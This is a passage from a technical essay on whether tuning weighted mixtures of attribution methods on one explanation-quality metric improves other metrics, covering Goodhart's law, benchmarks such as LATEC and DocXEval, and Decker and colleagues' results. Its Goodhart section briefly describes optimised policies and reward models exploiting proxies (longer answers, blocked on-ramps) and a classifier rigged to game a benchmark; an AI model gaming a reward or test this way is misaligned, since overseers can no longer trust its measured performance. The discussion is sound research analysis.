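The last term can't be negative, because $\mathcal{Q}_B$ is an average of squares. A small step therefore helps only if the middle term is negative. Even then the last term grows faster, so the full step may overshoot. The best fraction is

$$t^* = -\frac{\omega_0^TM_Bd}{d^TM_Bd}$$

and the full step beats the plain average only if $t^*$ is above one half. In the pixel example $t^*$ is 2/3 for $b = 0.7$, 1/3 for $b = 0.6$ and negative for $b = 0.4$. An evaluator who computes $t^*$ and stops there has of course tuned on the second metric too.

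The condition can also be stated in terms of gradients. Because the weights must sum to one, only the part of each metric's gradient that keeps the sum fixed matters. Subtracting the mean of the gradient's entries from each entry gives this part. If the angle between the two restricted gradients is below 90 degrees, a small enough gradient step on one metric also improves the other. With three or more methods, the solver may not follow the gradient to the optimum, so the sign of the middle term is the safer check.

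Smoothing is a real case where a modest step helps two metrics of different properties. Yeh and colleagues average an attribution over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does with gradients. This tends to lower sensitivity. They also prove that the smoothed attribution's infidelity is at most the average infidelity of the original attribution around the input, multiplied by

$$\frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}}$$

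$C_1$ is small if the model's response to a perturbation varies little compared with the attribution's errors across the noisy copies. $C_2$ is at most 1 and is small if the errors at neighbouring points tend to cancel. When the factor is well below 1, smoothing mostly removes noise that had nothing to do with the model.

On small images of handwritten digits, smoothing the gradient lowered its maximum sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. But infidelity can improve much less than sensitivity. On ImageNet photographs, smoothing Integrated Gradients roughly halved sensitivity, from 0.93 to 0.48, but only lowered infidelity from 0.24 to 0.23. The smoothing also has to stay modest, because averaging over a very wide neighbourhood would make the attribution nearly the same for every input.

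### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This version covers several kinds of failure, which don't all have the same implications for whether a gain on one metric carries over to another. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four of them.

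The mildest form of Goodhart's law is regressional. A metric is an imperfect proxy, so choosing the highest score also selects for whatever separates the proxy from the goal. Suppose an attribution's score is its true faithfulness plus an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. An attribution that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be only 1 point above average in true faithfulness. Here the gain shrinks but doesn't reverse. However, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, the proxy and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top scores.

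In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes the proxy beyond the range in which it was related to the goal. Among ordinary attributions, lower sensitivity may well go with less noise, but the lowest sensitivity belongs to a constant attribution, which is uninformative. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the two variants to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal one as harder to anticipate.

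The causal variant arises when an intervention changes the metric through something that has no effect on the goal. In the pixel example, the attribution $(8, 2)$ has an infidelity of 27.54 on the first metric. Dividing both scores by ten lowers it to 0 without changing the ranking of the pixels, the faithfulness correlation or the result of a deletion test. For language models, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be longer, a learned quality score may come to depend on length, and optimising the score then produces longer answers that are no better.

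Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a causal case that matters when choosing a held-out metric. Scores on two school tests are correlated, partly because both depend on general test-taking skills. If a teacher trains those skills, both scores may rise, but the correlation between them will probably fall. Two attribution metrics that replace removed pixels with the same black patch could similarly both depend on how the network reacts to that patch. An attribution that highlights the places where a black patch disrupts the network would do well on both metrics, whether or not the network relied on those places in the original image.

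The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law needs someone whose aims differ from the evaluator's, such as a developer who wants a model to look well explained. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) added a detector to text classifiers to recognise inputs with words removed, and changed the classifiers' confidence only on those inputs. Comprehensiveness rose sharply while the predictions and explanations for ordinary texts stayed the same. Tuning the weights of fixed attributions can't do this because it doesn't change the model.

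A proxy does not always fail when it is strongly optimised. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to choose actions by maximising a numerical reward. They optimised a proxy reward with increasing pressure in many small simulated environments and tracked the true reward, which rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments.

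Their explanation resembles the one for small and full steps. If the angle between the two rewards, restricted to what policies can achieve, is below 90 degrees, the first steps from a policy inside the achievable region raise both. Later the policy reaches the edge of that region and has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true reward. With squared-error metrics, the reversal can come sooner, because curvature alone can cause it before any weight reaches 0 or 1.

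Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping early, which requires an upper limit on the angle. The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but the average loss of reward ranged from 10 to 44 per cent, depending on the environment. Stopping partway to the tuned weights involves a similar trade-off. With $b = 0.6$, going half the distance, to $w = 0.65$, keeps three quarters of the gain on the first metric and improves the second score from 0.01 to 0.0025.

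### Why a correlation can break

A correlation between two metrics across existing attributions does not by itself show that a gain on one will bring a gain on the other, because tuning produces new attributions, which may not follow the same pattern. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) makes this point about leaderboards. A score may be valid for the first systems researchers test, but those systems stop being representative once people build new ones mainly to raise the score.

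Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, study the same problem in reinforcement learning. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under some ordinary "base" policy. In a traffic simulator, average speed correlates with short commutes as long as the cars behave like human drivers. A policy optimised for average speed makes the self-driving cars block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely but the cars on the ramps never arrive. In all five environments tested, optimising the proxy without restraint gave a lower true reward than the base policy.

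They also prove how much restraint is enough. Measure each gain in standard deviations under the base policy, and let $r$ be the correlation between the two rewards there. Then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac1r\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. It is 0 if the behaviour is the same and becomes large when the new policy often does things that are rare under the base policy. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain only while $\chi^2$ is below about 2.8. If the new policy does things the base policy never does, the theorem doesn't apply. It concerns policies, so it can't be used directly on attributions, but the reasoning carries over. A correlation between metrics is better evidence about attributions that resemble the existing ones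 than about those that don't.

A successor, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), trains against every proxy that correlates well enough with the true reward. A similar approach for attributions would choose weights for the worst plausible metric. If an evaluator knows only that $b$ lies between 0.4 and 0.8, the worst possible score is 0.04 for a weight of 0.6 and 0.16 for a weight of 0.8.

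Transfer may also work in one direction only. Pu, Lian and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Surrogates*, study metrics for classification and ranking. They define regret as the shortfall from the best achievable score, and ask how large the regret on metric B can be when the regret on metric A is at most $\varepsilon$:

$$\Psi_{A\to B}(\varepsilon) = \sup\{\text{regret on } B \;:\; \text{regret on } A \le \varepsilon\}$$

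If $\Psi_{A\to B}(0)$ is above zero, a perfect result on A doesn't ensure a perfect result on B. This happens when A is accuracy and B is ranking. A classifier that only predicts whether each item is more likely relevant than not can be as accurate as possible and still rank an item with a 60 per cent chance of being relevant above one with a 90 per cent chance. A small enough ranking regret does, however, limit the regret on accuracy.

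In the pixel example, $\Psi(0)$ is $(0.8-b)^2$ in both directions. The relationship between infidelity and faithfulness correlation is less symmetrical. If an attribution has an infidelity of zero, its predicted output changes equal the actual ones, so its faithfulness correlation on the same perturbations is 1, provided the changes vary. But infidelity can still be high when the correlation is 1, because the scores could all be ten times too large. There is therefore more reason to expect a gain on infidelity to carry over to faithfulness correlation than the reverse, at least when both use the same perturbations.

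### What averaging guarantees without tuning

The decomposition theorem of Decker and colleagues requires only that the weights are non-negative and sum to one, so where they came from makes no difference. It holds for any generalized L2 metric with a fixed target, meaning a $\gamma_2$ that doesn't depend on the weights. That includes metrics that played no part in the tuning. For a held-out metric of this kind,

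$$\mathcal{Q}_B(\phi^\omega) \;\le\; \sum_i\omega_i\,\mathcal{Q}_B(\phi^i) \;\le\; \max_i\,\mathcal{Q}_B(\phi^i)$$

The same holds for average sensitivity with squared distances, even though its target moves with the weights.

The mixture therefore can't score worse on the held-out metric than the worst of the candidates, however badly the tuned metric was chosen. With $b = 0.4$, for example, no permitted weight gives a second score above 0.36, which is what $(1, 0)$ scores alone. A search over arbitrary pixel scores has no such limit. It also has to set tens of thousands of numbers for a photograph, one per pixel, while tuning a mixture of seven methods sets only six independent numbers.

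The ceiling depends on the worst candidate, so including a constant attribution in the set still makes it useless. It also doesn't apply to metrics outside the L2 class, such as faithfulness correlation or the deletion tests. Restricting the candidates limits both the damage and how good the result can be.

The inequality also means that a mixture matches or beats the weighted mean of its members on these held-out metrics even if nobody tuned it, and it often beats every member. Comparing a tuned mixture only with single methods can therefore make the gains from tuning appear to carry over when they don't. With $b = 0.6$, the two single methods have errors of 0.16 and 0.36 on the second metric, and the tuned mixture has an error of 0.04, which is at least three quarters lower than either. But the plain average has an error of 0.01, so tuning made the error four times as large.

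Outperforming single methods is therefore weak evidence that a gain has carried over. The appropriate baseline is the plain average of the same candidates, which gets the benefit of averaging without using any metric.

### Transfer gain and recovered share

This suggests a simple measure. The *transfer gain* is the improvement on a held-out metric, over the plain average, that comes from tuning on another metric. When lower scores are better,

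$$\text{transfer gain} = \mathcal{Q}_B(\text{plain average}) - \mathcal{Q}_B(\text{tuned on } A)$$

Its size is hard to judge alone, since a gain of 0.03 may be nearly everything the candidates allow or hardly any of it. The *recovered share* therefore divides it by the gain from tuning on the held-out metric directly:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\mathcal{Q}_B(\text{plain average}) - \mathcal{Q}_B(\text{tuned on } A)}{\mathcal{Q}_B(\text{plain average}) - \mathcal{Q}_B(\text{tuned on } B)}$$

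In the pixel example, tuning on the second metric directly always reaches 0, so the denominator is the plain average's score.

| Optimum $b$ of the second metric | Better single method | Plain average | Tuned on the first metric | Transfer gain | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.03 | −300% |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.16 | −0.15 | −1,500% |

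The tuned mixture does at least as well as the better single method in every row, including the two where tuning did harm.

With the same candidates and exact optimisation, the recovered share can't exceed 100 per cent, but it has no lower limit. It becomes unstable when the plain average is close to the best mixture, because the denominator is close to zero. The −1,500 per cent in the last row reflects a small possible gain as much as a large loss. It therefore makes sense to report the transfer gain alongside the share. Over many images, it also makes sense to average the gains before dividing, so that a few images with tiny denominators don't dominate the result.

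## How far do the metrics agree about existing attributions?

If two metrics rank untuned attributions similarly, improving attributions on one metric is more likely to improve them on the other. Tuning can still break this correlation, but measuring it is a sensible first step, and several studies have done so.

### Testing metrics like psychological tests

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne et al., 2019) borrows its approach from psychology, where a test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure and reliable if it gives consistent results. Checking whether a faithfulness metric is valid would require the true scores, but its reliability can be tested without them, and an unreliable metric can't be valid.

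They trained one small network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny colour photographs, and explained its predictions with four attribution methods. Their baseline was an edge detector, which outlines objects without using the network. They scored the attributions with deletion tests in both orders and a single-pixel variant of faithfulness correlation, which correlates each pixel's score with the drop in output when only that pixel changes. To remove a pixel, they replaced it with either the dataset's average colour or a random one.

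One of their reliability tests measures whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order on every image. It uses Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings look random. Another test measures whether the images that score well under one method also score well under the others. The test most relevant to transfer takes the attributions from a single method and correlates two metrics' scores across images.

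The results showed that the metrics could be unreliable on individual images, that details such as the replacement colour significantly affected the scores, and that the metrics did not seem to measure the same notion of faithfulness. A deletion test might therefore identify the better method on average but still score a particular heatmap poorly or well for the wrong reasons. This matters for any approach that tunes the weights separately for each prediction. Later work, such as *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), adopted some of the same reliability tests.

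### Agreement across methods, images or attributions

Two metrics can agree at one level of comparison and disagree at another. Suppose methods P and Q each explain three images, and metrics A and B score the explanations, with higher scores being better.

| | P on metric A | P on metric B | Q on metric A | Q on metric B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Image 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
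| Image 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 5 | 5.67 | 4.67 | 4 |

The metrics agree across methods, since P has the better average on both. They also agree across images, since both score image 1 highest and image 3 lowest whichever method is used. Agreement across images can arise because some images are easier to score well on. For instance, if the model is very confident about an image, its output has further to fall, which can raise every metric based on a fall in output.

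But the metrics rank P and Q in opposite orders on images 2 and 3. Someone who picked each image's attribution by metric A would choose Q for those two. Compared with using P throughout, this would raise the average on A from 5 to 5.67 and lower the average on B from 5.67 to 5.

Tuning involves comparing different attributions of the same input, so correlations across those attributions would be the most informative about transfer. The large benchmarks mostly average over inputs first and then report correlations across methods. The level at which correlations were computed also made a difference in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026). Within one combination of dataset, model and data split, a new metric had rank correlations of 0.452 with faithfulness correlation and 0.433 with infidelity.

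### A large benchmark on images and 3D data

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, a benchmark that applies up to 17 attribution methods to images, 3D volumes such as medical scans, and point clouds (sets of points that outline an object). It uses three datasets and three network architectures for each type of data. Klein and colleagues scored the attributions on 20 metrics, 11 of which measure faithfulness, and ranked the methods on each metric.

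One way to measure agreement is to test whether a method's ranks on different metrics vary significantly less than random ranks would. On images, they usually did for Kernel SHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, which all approximate Shapley values. For occlusion and three other methods, they did in only about 27 per cent of cases. When only the faithfulness metrics were counted, they never did for occlusion.

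Of the 17 methods tested on images, occlusion came second on faithfulness correlation and third on a test that removes whole patches, but 14th on infidelity and 16th on a test that removes pixels in small steps. Klein and colleagues attribute this to occlusion scoring whole patches rather than single pixels, which helps it on a metric that also removes whole patches.

Metrics with similar mechanisms tended to rank the methods alike. On images, the tests that delete or insert pixels step by step correlated positively with faithfulness correlation and a closely related metric. But ROAD, which fills in the missing pixels more realistically, correlated negatively with these metrics, as did a metric that compares the attribution scores with the uncertainty in the model's output. The negative correlation suggests that a gain on one deletion test could come with a loss on another that differs mainly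 in how it fills in the missing pixels, though it doesn't show which metric is wrong.

The ranks that Klein and colleagues publish also let us compare infidelity directly with faithfulness correlation. Across the 17 methods on images, the rank correlation between the two metrics is only about 0.15. It rises to about 0.4 without the three attention methods, which use a transformer's internal attention weights as scores. On point clouds, leaving out the attention methods instead lowers the correlation, from about 0.3 to about −0.35. With so few methods, the correlation depends heavily on which ones are included, so none of these four numbers deserves much weight alone. Still, they give little support for assuming that the two metrics are interchangeable.

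The robustness metrics also fall into groups. On images, Integrated Gradients ranked first on maximum sensitivity but 11th or 12th on the three relative stability metrics. Expected Gradients ranked first on all three relative stability metrics but seventh on maximum sensitivity. Improving an attribution on one robustness metric may therefore not improve it on another.

### Infidelity as the odd one out

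*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for models that read documents such as forms, receipts and scanned letters. It tests 13 attribution methods with 17 metrics, on eight datasets and four models. It computes the correlations between metrics across methods, pooling the rankings over datasets and models.

Five faithfulness metrics correlated strongly with one another: a deletion test, the gap between the two deletion orders, faithfulness correlation, a version of faithfulness correlation that removes one feature at a time, and a version of sufficiency that adds features back in order of importance. Average and maximum sensitivity also ranked the methods similarly, so tuning on one may improve the other.

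Infidelity, however, did not correlate with any other faithfulness metric. This matters because Decker and colleagues tune their mixtures to infidelity, alone or together with average sensitivity. If the lack of correlation held generally, lower infidelity would be no reason to expect better results on a deletion test or on faithfulness correlation.

Saifullah and colleagues found nearly identical infidelity scores for all methods except two based on attention, so there was hardly any variation for another metric to correlate with. They concluded that infidelity was unsuitable for evaluation in their setting, but their results don't show that it measures something unrelated to the other metrics.

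The choice of perturbation may explain part of the problem. Saifullah and colleagues define infidelity using a perturbation that replaces the whole input with a reference input plus a little random noise. This changes every feature at once, so it mainly tests whether the scores add up to the right total. In the two-pixel example, suppose that removing both pixels lowers the output by 1. The scores in every mixture $(w, 1-w)$ also add up to 1, so every mixture has an infidelity of 0.

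They also tested Sensitivity-N, which uses the same squared error as infidelity but replaces a random 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the features. Its correlations with the other faithfulness metrics were around 0.5 to 0.65. Decker and colleagues blur a random fifth of the image, which is closer to Sensitivity-N than to replacing everything, so these moderate correlations are probably a better guide to their method than the lack of correlation for the noisy version.

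Even those numbers may not apply to photographs. All four document models are transformers, two take only text as input, and only one takes images. Most of the metrics in *DocXEval* work on whole words and image patches instead of single pixels. The five metrics that agreed strongly use the same feature groups and the same reference values for removed features, so some of their agreement may come from these choices, which a different evaluator might not make.

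### When each metric prefers a different attribution

The disagreement so far could mean that some of the metrics are bad, but *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that metrics can disagree even when each one is computed perfectly. It calls two metrics *rank-non-equivalent* if, for some model and input, they rank two attributions in opposite orders.

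A proof shows that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are pairwise rank-non-equivalent, meaning that any two of them can rank the same attributions differently. The example is a model with four features, each present or absent. The output is 20 when all four are present, and removing each feature on its own lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Infidelity compares the attribution scores with these four drops, while sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the two features with the highest scores.

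| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution scores best on one metric. The one in the top row exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but its two highest-ranked features produce an output of only 1 on their own, whereas features 2 and 3 produce 7. Feature 1 has a large effect on the output when the other features are present, but very little when most of them are absent. The model behaves reasonably, in that adding a feature never lowers its output.

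This example compares attributions of a single input, which is the right level for tuning. It proves that reversals are possible, but doesn't show how often they happen in trained networks. The strong correlations in *DocXEval* suggest that some faithfulness metrics may agree most of the time.

For an additive model, in which each feature contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others, the metrics agree on the top features. An attribution with zero infidelity on single removals gives each feature its exact contribution. Its top two features are then the two that contribute most, so it also gets the best possible sufficiency and comprehensiveness. How much the metrics conflict therefore depends partly on how strongly the features interact.

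### Is faithfulness one thing?

Shanklin and colleagues explain the reversals by breaking each metric into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results into one number. They rewrite eight metrics in this form. For example, infidelity averages over many randomly altered inputs, whereas comprehensiveness makes a single comparison.

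They argue that the general idea of faithfulness leaves these choices open. An explanation is faithful if it makes an accurate claim about the model, but a list of scores doesn't make a definite claim. The scores could be read as a prediction of what happens when features change, a ranking of the features, or a way to pick out a few important ones, and the same attribution can be accurate on one reading but not on another.

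On this view, the purpose of an explanation has to justify the choice of metric. The case study is the notice that US lenders must send to rejected loan applicants, stating the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither does anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the record of credit use alone would lower the risk score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If that record was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

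The purpose of the notice rules out some choices but leaves more than one. Ranking each factor by the effect of correcting it alone also fails in some cases. If a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one changes nothing, so both factors get a score of zero.

The alternative is to treat the metrics as noisy measurements of one underlying quality, like readings from several thermometers in the same room. This is the natural way to interpret the test for consistency between metrics that Tomsett and colleagues took from psychology. It is also a reason to combine many metrics. Klein and colleagues do this by averaging a method's ranks across them, though they also report the spread of the ranks.

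The two views lead to different expectations about transfer. If metrics A and B measure the same quality with independent errors, a gain on A should bring a smaller gain on B. In the simplest version, the expected gain on B is the gain on A times the correlation between the two metrics, with both gains measured in standard deviations. At correlations of 0.5 to 0.65, roughly half to two thirds of the gain would carry over. Averaging several metrics would give a better target for tuning, because their errors would partly cancel.

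If the metrics test different claims, how far an improvement on one carries over to another should depend on how much their claims and altered inputs overlap. Improving one metric can even worsen another. In the four-feature example, replacing the attribution in the bottom row with the one in the top row reduces infidelity to zero but lowers comprehensiveness from 19 to 14. Averaging the metrics would combine scores for different claims, and the result may not suit any particular use.

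The negative correlations in LATEC fit the second view better, because independent errors can weaken a correlation between two measurements of the same quality but can't make it negative. But systematic errors can make it negative, for instance if some deletion tests mostly measure how a network reacts to unnatural holes in an image. The two views are also partly compatible, because Shanklin and colleagues allow that the choice of replacement value may be a matter of measurement in some settings and part of the claim in others.

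Testing a mixture tuned to reduce infidelity on blurred patches would help distinguish the two views. If the metrics are noisy measures of one quality, the mixture should improve somewhat on most other faithfulness metrics. If they test different claims, it should improve mainly on metrics that also check predicted changes under partial removal, and it may get worse on sufficiency when the features interact strongly.

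## What did the tests of tuned aggregation on other metrics find?

The most direct evidence comes from the 2024 paper by Decker and colleagues that introduced the tuned weights. They also scored their mixtures on metrics they hadn't used to choose the weights, and concluded that the gains generalise. Their tables include the plain average, so readers can see how much of each gain came from tuning and how much from averaging alone.

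### How the experiments worked

Decker and colleagues explained predictions for 500 random ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they chose the weights using 50 random perturbations and scored the result on 200 new ones. They tested an infidelity-tuned mixture, a robustness-tuned mixture (whose weights minimise average sensitivity) and a joint mixture tuned to both.

The two main experiments combined different sets of explanation methods. The robustness experiment mixed seven gradient methods, among them guided backpropagation and VarGrad, which scores each pixel by how much its gradient varies across noisy copies of the image. It covered four convolutional networks and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions nor attention. The faithfulness experiment replaced four of the seven methods with Grad-CAM, two related methods and a version of SHAP. It covered three convolutional networks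 and two small transformers, DeiT and SwinT. The robustness-tuned mixture on ResNet18 is therefore not the same in both experiments.

A third experiment used the gradient methods again, but only on ResNet18, and added relative stability, ROAD, and versions of the faithfulness metrics that fill in the removed pixels differently.

On every metric in the paper, one of the three tuned mixtures has the best score. The claim of "generalizing improvements in explanation quality" is based on this result. But the best mixture is not always the same one, and it is easier for one of three mixtures to score best than for a single mixture to do well on a metric it wasn't tuned for.

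### Metrics close to the tuned one

Robustness tuning lowered maximum sensitivity, a metric closely related to average sensitivity, on all five networks. Compared with the plain average, the reduction was between 20 and 27 per cent on four networks and 10 per cent on MobileNetV2. On VGG16, for example, maximum sensitivity fell from 0.734 to 0.543.

Infidelity tuning likewise raised faithfulness correlation on all five networks in the other experiment. The correlation rose from 0.213 to 0.275 on SwinT and from 0.237 to 0.372 on DeiT, but only by 0.03 to 0.04 on the convolutional networks. Here too the two metrics are computed in mostly the same way, including the use of blurred patches. Decker and colleagues also adopt a normalisation from the original infidelity code without describing it. If it rescales the attributions to fit the output changes, it removes much of the sensitivity to scale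 that otherwise distinguishes infidelity from a correlation.

A single attribution method is sometimes a stronger baseline than the plain average. On every network in the faithfulness experiment, either SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM alone had lower infidelity than the plain average. On MobileNetV2, the infidelity-tuned mixture beat the plain average by 0.032 on faithfulness correlation, but beat Grad-CAM by only 0.006.

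The gains also held when the removed pixels were filled differently. Decker and colleagues kept the weights tuned on blurred patches and re-scored the ResNet18 mixtures with the removed pixels set to zero or to the image's mean. Infidelity fell from 3.16 to 2.82 with zeros and from 3.23 to 2.78 with the mean, and faithfulness correlation rose in both cases. The gains might not have carried over, since *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of attribution methods on deletion and insertion tests is highly sensitive to what replaces the missing pixels. Still, the three fillings are similar, because blurring, zeros and the mean all remove detail.

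Both kinds of near transfer appeared again on four datasets of smaller images (CIFAR-10 and three medical collections). Infidelity tuning raised faithfulness correlation by 0.07 to 0.10. Robustness tuning lowered maximum sensitivity by 4 to 11 per cent, a smaller drop than on most of the ImageNet networks.

### Relative stability and ROAD

The three relative stability metrics are a little less similar to average sensitivity. Robustness tuning lowered all three by nearly 40 per cent. Relative input stability, for instance, fell from 5.33 to 3.27.

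But guided backpropagation alone scored 3.61, so choosing it instead of mixing methods would have achieved 83 per cent of the tuned aggregate's improvement over the plain average.

Tuning the aggregation on infidelity improved average sensitivity on ResNet18, from 0.529 to 0.471, but made all three relative stability metrics worse. These two groups of robustness metrics also ranked methods differently in the benchmark by Klein and colleagues.

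Of the faithfulness metrics in these experiments, ROAD differs most from infidelity. The score here is the change in the output for the correct class after the highest-ranked pixels are removed. A more negative score is better because it means the output fell further.

| ResNet18 | 10% removed | 40% | 50% | 90% | Published average | Mean of the nine published levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
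| Plain average | −2.21 | −7.33 | −8.82 | −14.31 | −9.57 | −8.57 |
| Infidelity-tuned | −2.66 | −7.49 | −8.79 | −14.05 | −9.50 | −8.61 |
| Robustness-tuned | −3.36 | −8.78 | −10.15 | −14.68 | −10.37 | −9.71 |
| Joint | −3.30 | −8.62 | −9.96 | −14.58 | −10.25 | −9.58 |
| VarGrad alone | −2.37 | −8.45 | −10.05 | −14.67 | −9.84 | −9.40 |

The published average ROAD scores don't match the mean of the scores the paper lists for the nine removal levels, from 10 to 90 per cent, and the paper doesn't explain why. Depending on which average is used, the infidelity-tuned mixture does slightly worse or slightly better than the plain average of the attributions, but the difference is tiny either way. Across all levels, almost none of the gain on infidelity carried over to ROAD.

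The results at individual removal levels are more informative than either average. The infidelity-tuned mixture scores better than the plain average up to 40 per cent removal and worse from 50 per cent. So tuning seems to have improved the choice of the most important pixels but slightly worsened the ranking of the rest. This would help someone who looks only at the brightest part of a heatmap.

Oddly, tuning for robustness improved ROAD much more than tuning for faithfulness did. This may be because guided backpropagation and VarGrad, the two steadiest methods on ResNet18, were also the two best single methods on ROAD by a wide margin, so tuning for robustness would have tended to favour them. This is a guess, because Decker and colleagues published the distribution of weights only for the joint mixture. But on the recomputed means, VarGrad alone achieves 73 per cent of the robustness-tuned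 mixture's gain over the plain average. The same tuning might not improve ROAD if the steadiest candidates were poor at finding important pixels.

### From robustness to faithfulness, and back

Calculating the recovered share requires a mixture tuned directly on the held-out metric. These experiments include such mixtures only for infidelity and average sensitivity, a useful pair because they measure different properties. The shares below come from the published scores.

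| Held-out metric and network | Plain average | Tuned on the other metric | Tuned directly | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, DenseNet121 | 2.661 | 2.678 | 2.390 | −6% |
| Infidelity, ResNet18 | 2.928 | 2.956 | 2.595 | −8% |
| Infidelity, MobileNetV2 | 0.479 | 0.483 | 0.443 | −11% |
| Infidelity, DeiT | 0.449 | 0.407 | 0.335 | 37% |
| Infidelity, SwinT | 0.377 | 0.366 | 0.335 | 26% |
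| Average sensitivity, VGG16 | 0.596 | 0.644 | 0.424 | −28% |
| Average sensitivity, AlexNet | 0.480 | 0.535 | 0.349 | −42% |
| Average sensitivity, ResNet18 | 0.529 | 0.471 | 0.410 | 49% |
| Average sensitivity, MobileNetV2 | 0.586 | 0.792 | 0.505 | −254% |
| Average sensitivity, MLP-Mixer | 0.663 | 0.696 | 0.473 | −17% |

Tuning for either infidelity or sensitivity improved the other metric in three of ten cases. Tuning for infidelity made explanations less stable on four of five networks. On MobileNetV2, it raised sensitivity by more than twice as much as tuning for sensitivity directly lowered it.

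Tuning for robustness slightly worsened infidelity on the three convolutional networks and improved it on the two transformers. Faithfulness correlation also worsened on all three convolutional networks and improved on both transformers. This agreement makes the difference between network types more believable, but the two metrics are too similar for it to count as independent confirmation.

On DeiT, one of the transformers, the robustness-tuned mixture had lower (better) infidelity than the plain average, but two single methods did better still. The mixture scored 0.407, compared with 0.385 for Grad-CAM and 0.392 for SmoothGrad. The plain average was a weak baseline because it gave equal weight to some poor candidates, such as EigenCAM at 0.568. Tuning on robustness may have helped mainly by reducing their weight.

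Even on a single network, the choice of candidate methods can determine whether robustness tuning improves or worsens infidelity. On ResNet18 in the faithfulness experiment, robustness tuning worsened infidelity by an amount equal to 8 per cent of the possible gain. With the seven gradient methods as candidates, it lowered infidelity from 3.16 to 2.97 when zeros replaced the removed pixels. The mixture tuned for infidelity reached 2.82. Decker and colleagues tuned that mixture on blurred patches, and one tuned on zeros should do at least as well, so robustness tuning recovered at most 56 per cent of the possible gain. When the mean replaced the removed pixels, it recovered at most 67 per cent.

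These results used different candidates and different fillings, but the candidates seem the more likely cause of the difference between them. Guided backpropagation was available only in the second set. On ResNet18 it was the most stable single method and, with the mean as filling, also the one with the lowest infidelity. When one candidate does well on both metrics, tuning on either one moves the aggregate towards it.

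Each of these shares is specific to a pair of metrics, a network and a set of candidates, so I would not read any of them as a fixed rate of trade-off between robustness and faithfulness.

### Tuning on both metrics at once

The joint mixture is the strongest evidence for the paper's conclusion. It beat the plain average on every metric that Decker and colleagues reported for it, on every network and dataset. Two of those metrics, infidelity and average sensitivity, were used to choose its weights, so their improvement shows only that one mixture can improve both. But maximum sensitivity, faithfulness correlation, relative stability and ROAD also improved, and none of them was used to choose the weights.

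The joint objective preserved gains in robustness fairly reliably, but gains in faithfulness much less reliably. For average sensitivity, which measures robustness, the joint mixture kept between 62 and 98 per cent of the gain from tuning on that metric alone. For infidelity, which measures faithfulness, it kept 96 per cent on DeiT, but 33 per cent on MobileNetV2 and only 6 per cent on PathMNIST, a collection of tissue images.

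The joint mixture beat single methods less consistently than it beat the plain average. On faithfulness correlation, Grad-CAM alone did better on all three convolutional networks, though on ResNet18 the difference was only 0.459 against 0.458. On relative stability, the joint mixture scored about the same as guided backpropagation (3.62 against 3.61 for the input version).

Decker and colleagues recommend joint tuning as the default when both properties matter. That is a sensible precaution, given how infidelity tuning alone affected average sensitivity. But joint tuning doesn't show that improving one property improves the other, because the solver optimizes both.

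### Adding more methods

To find out how many candidates are useful, Decker and colleagues increased the number from two to seven on ResNet18, using 100 images. The gains levelled off quickly:

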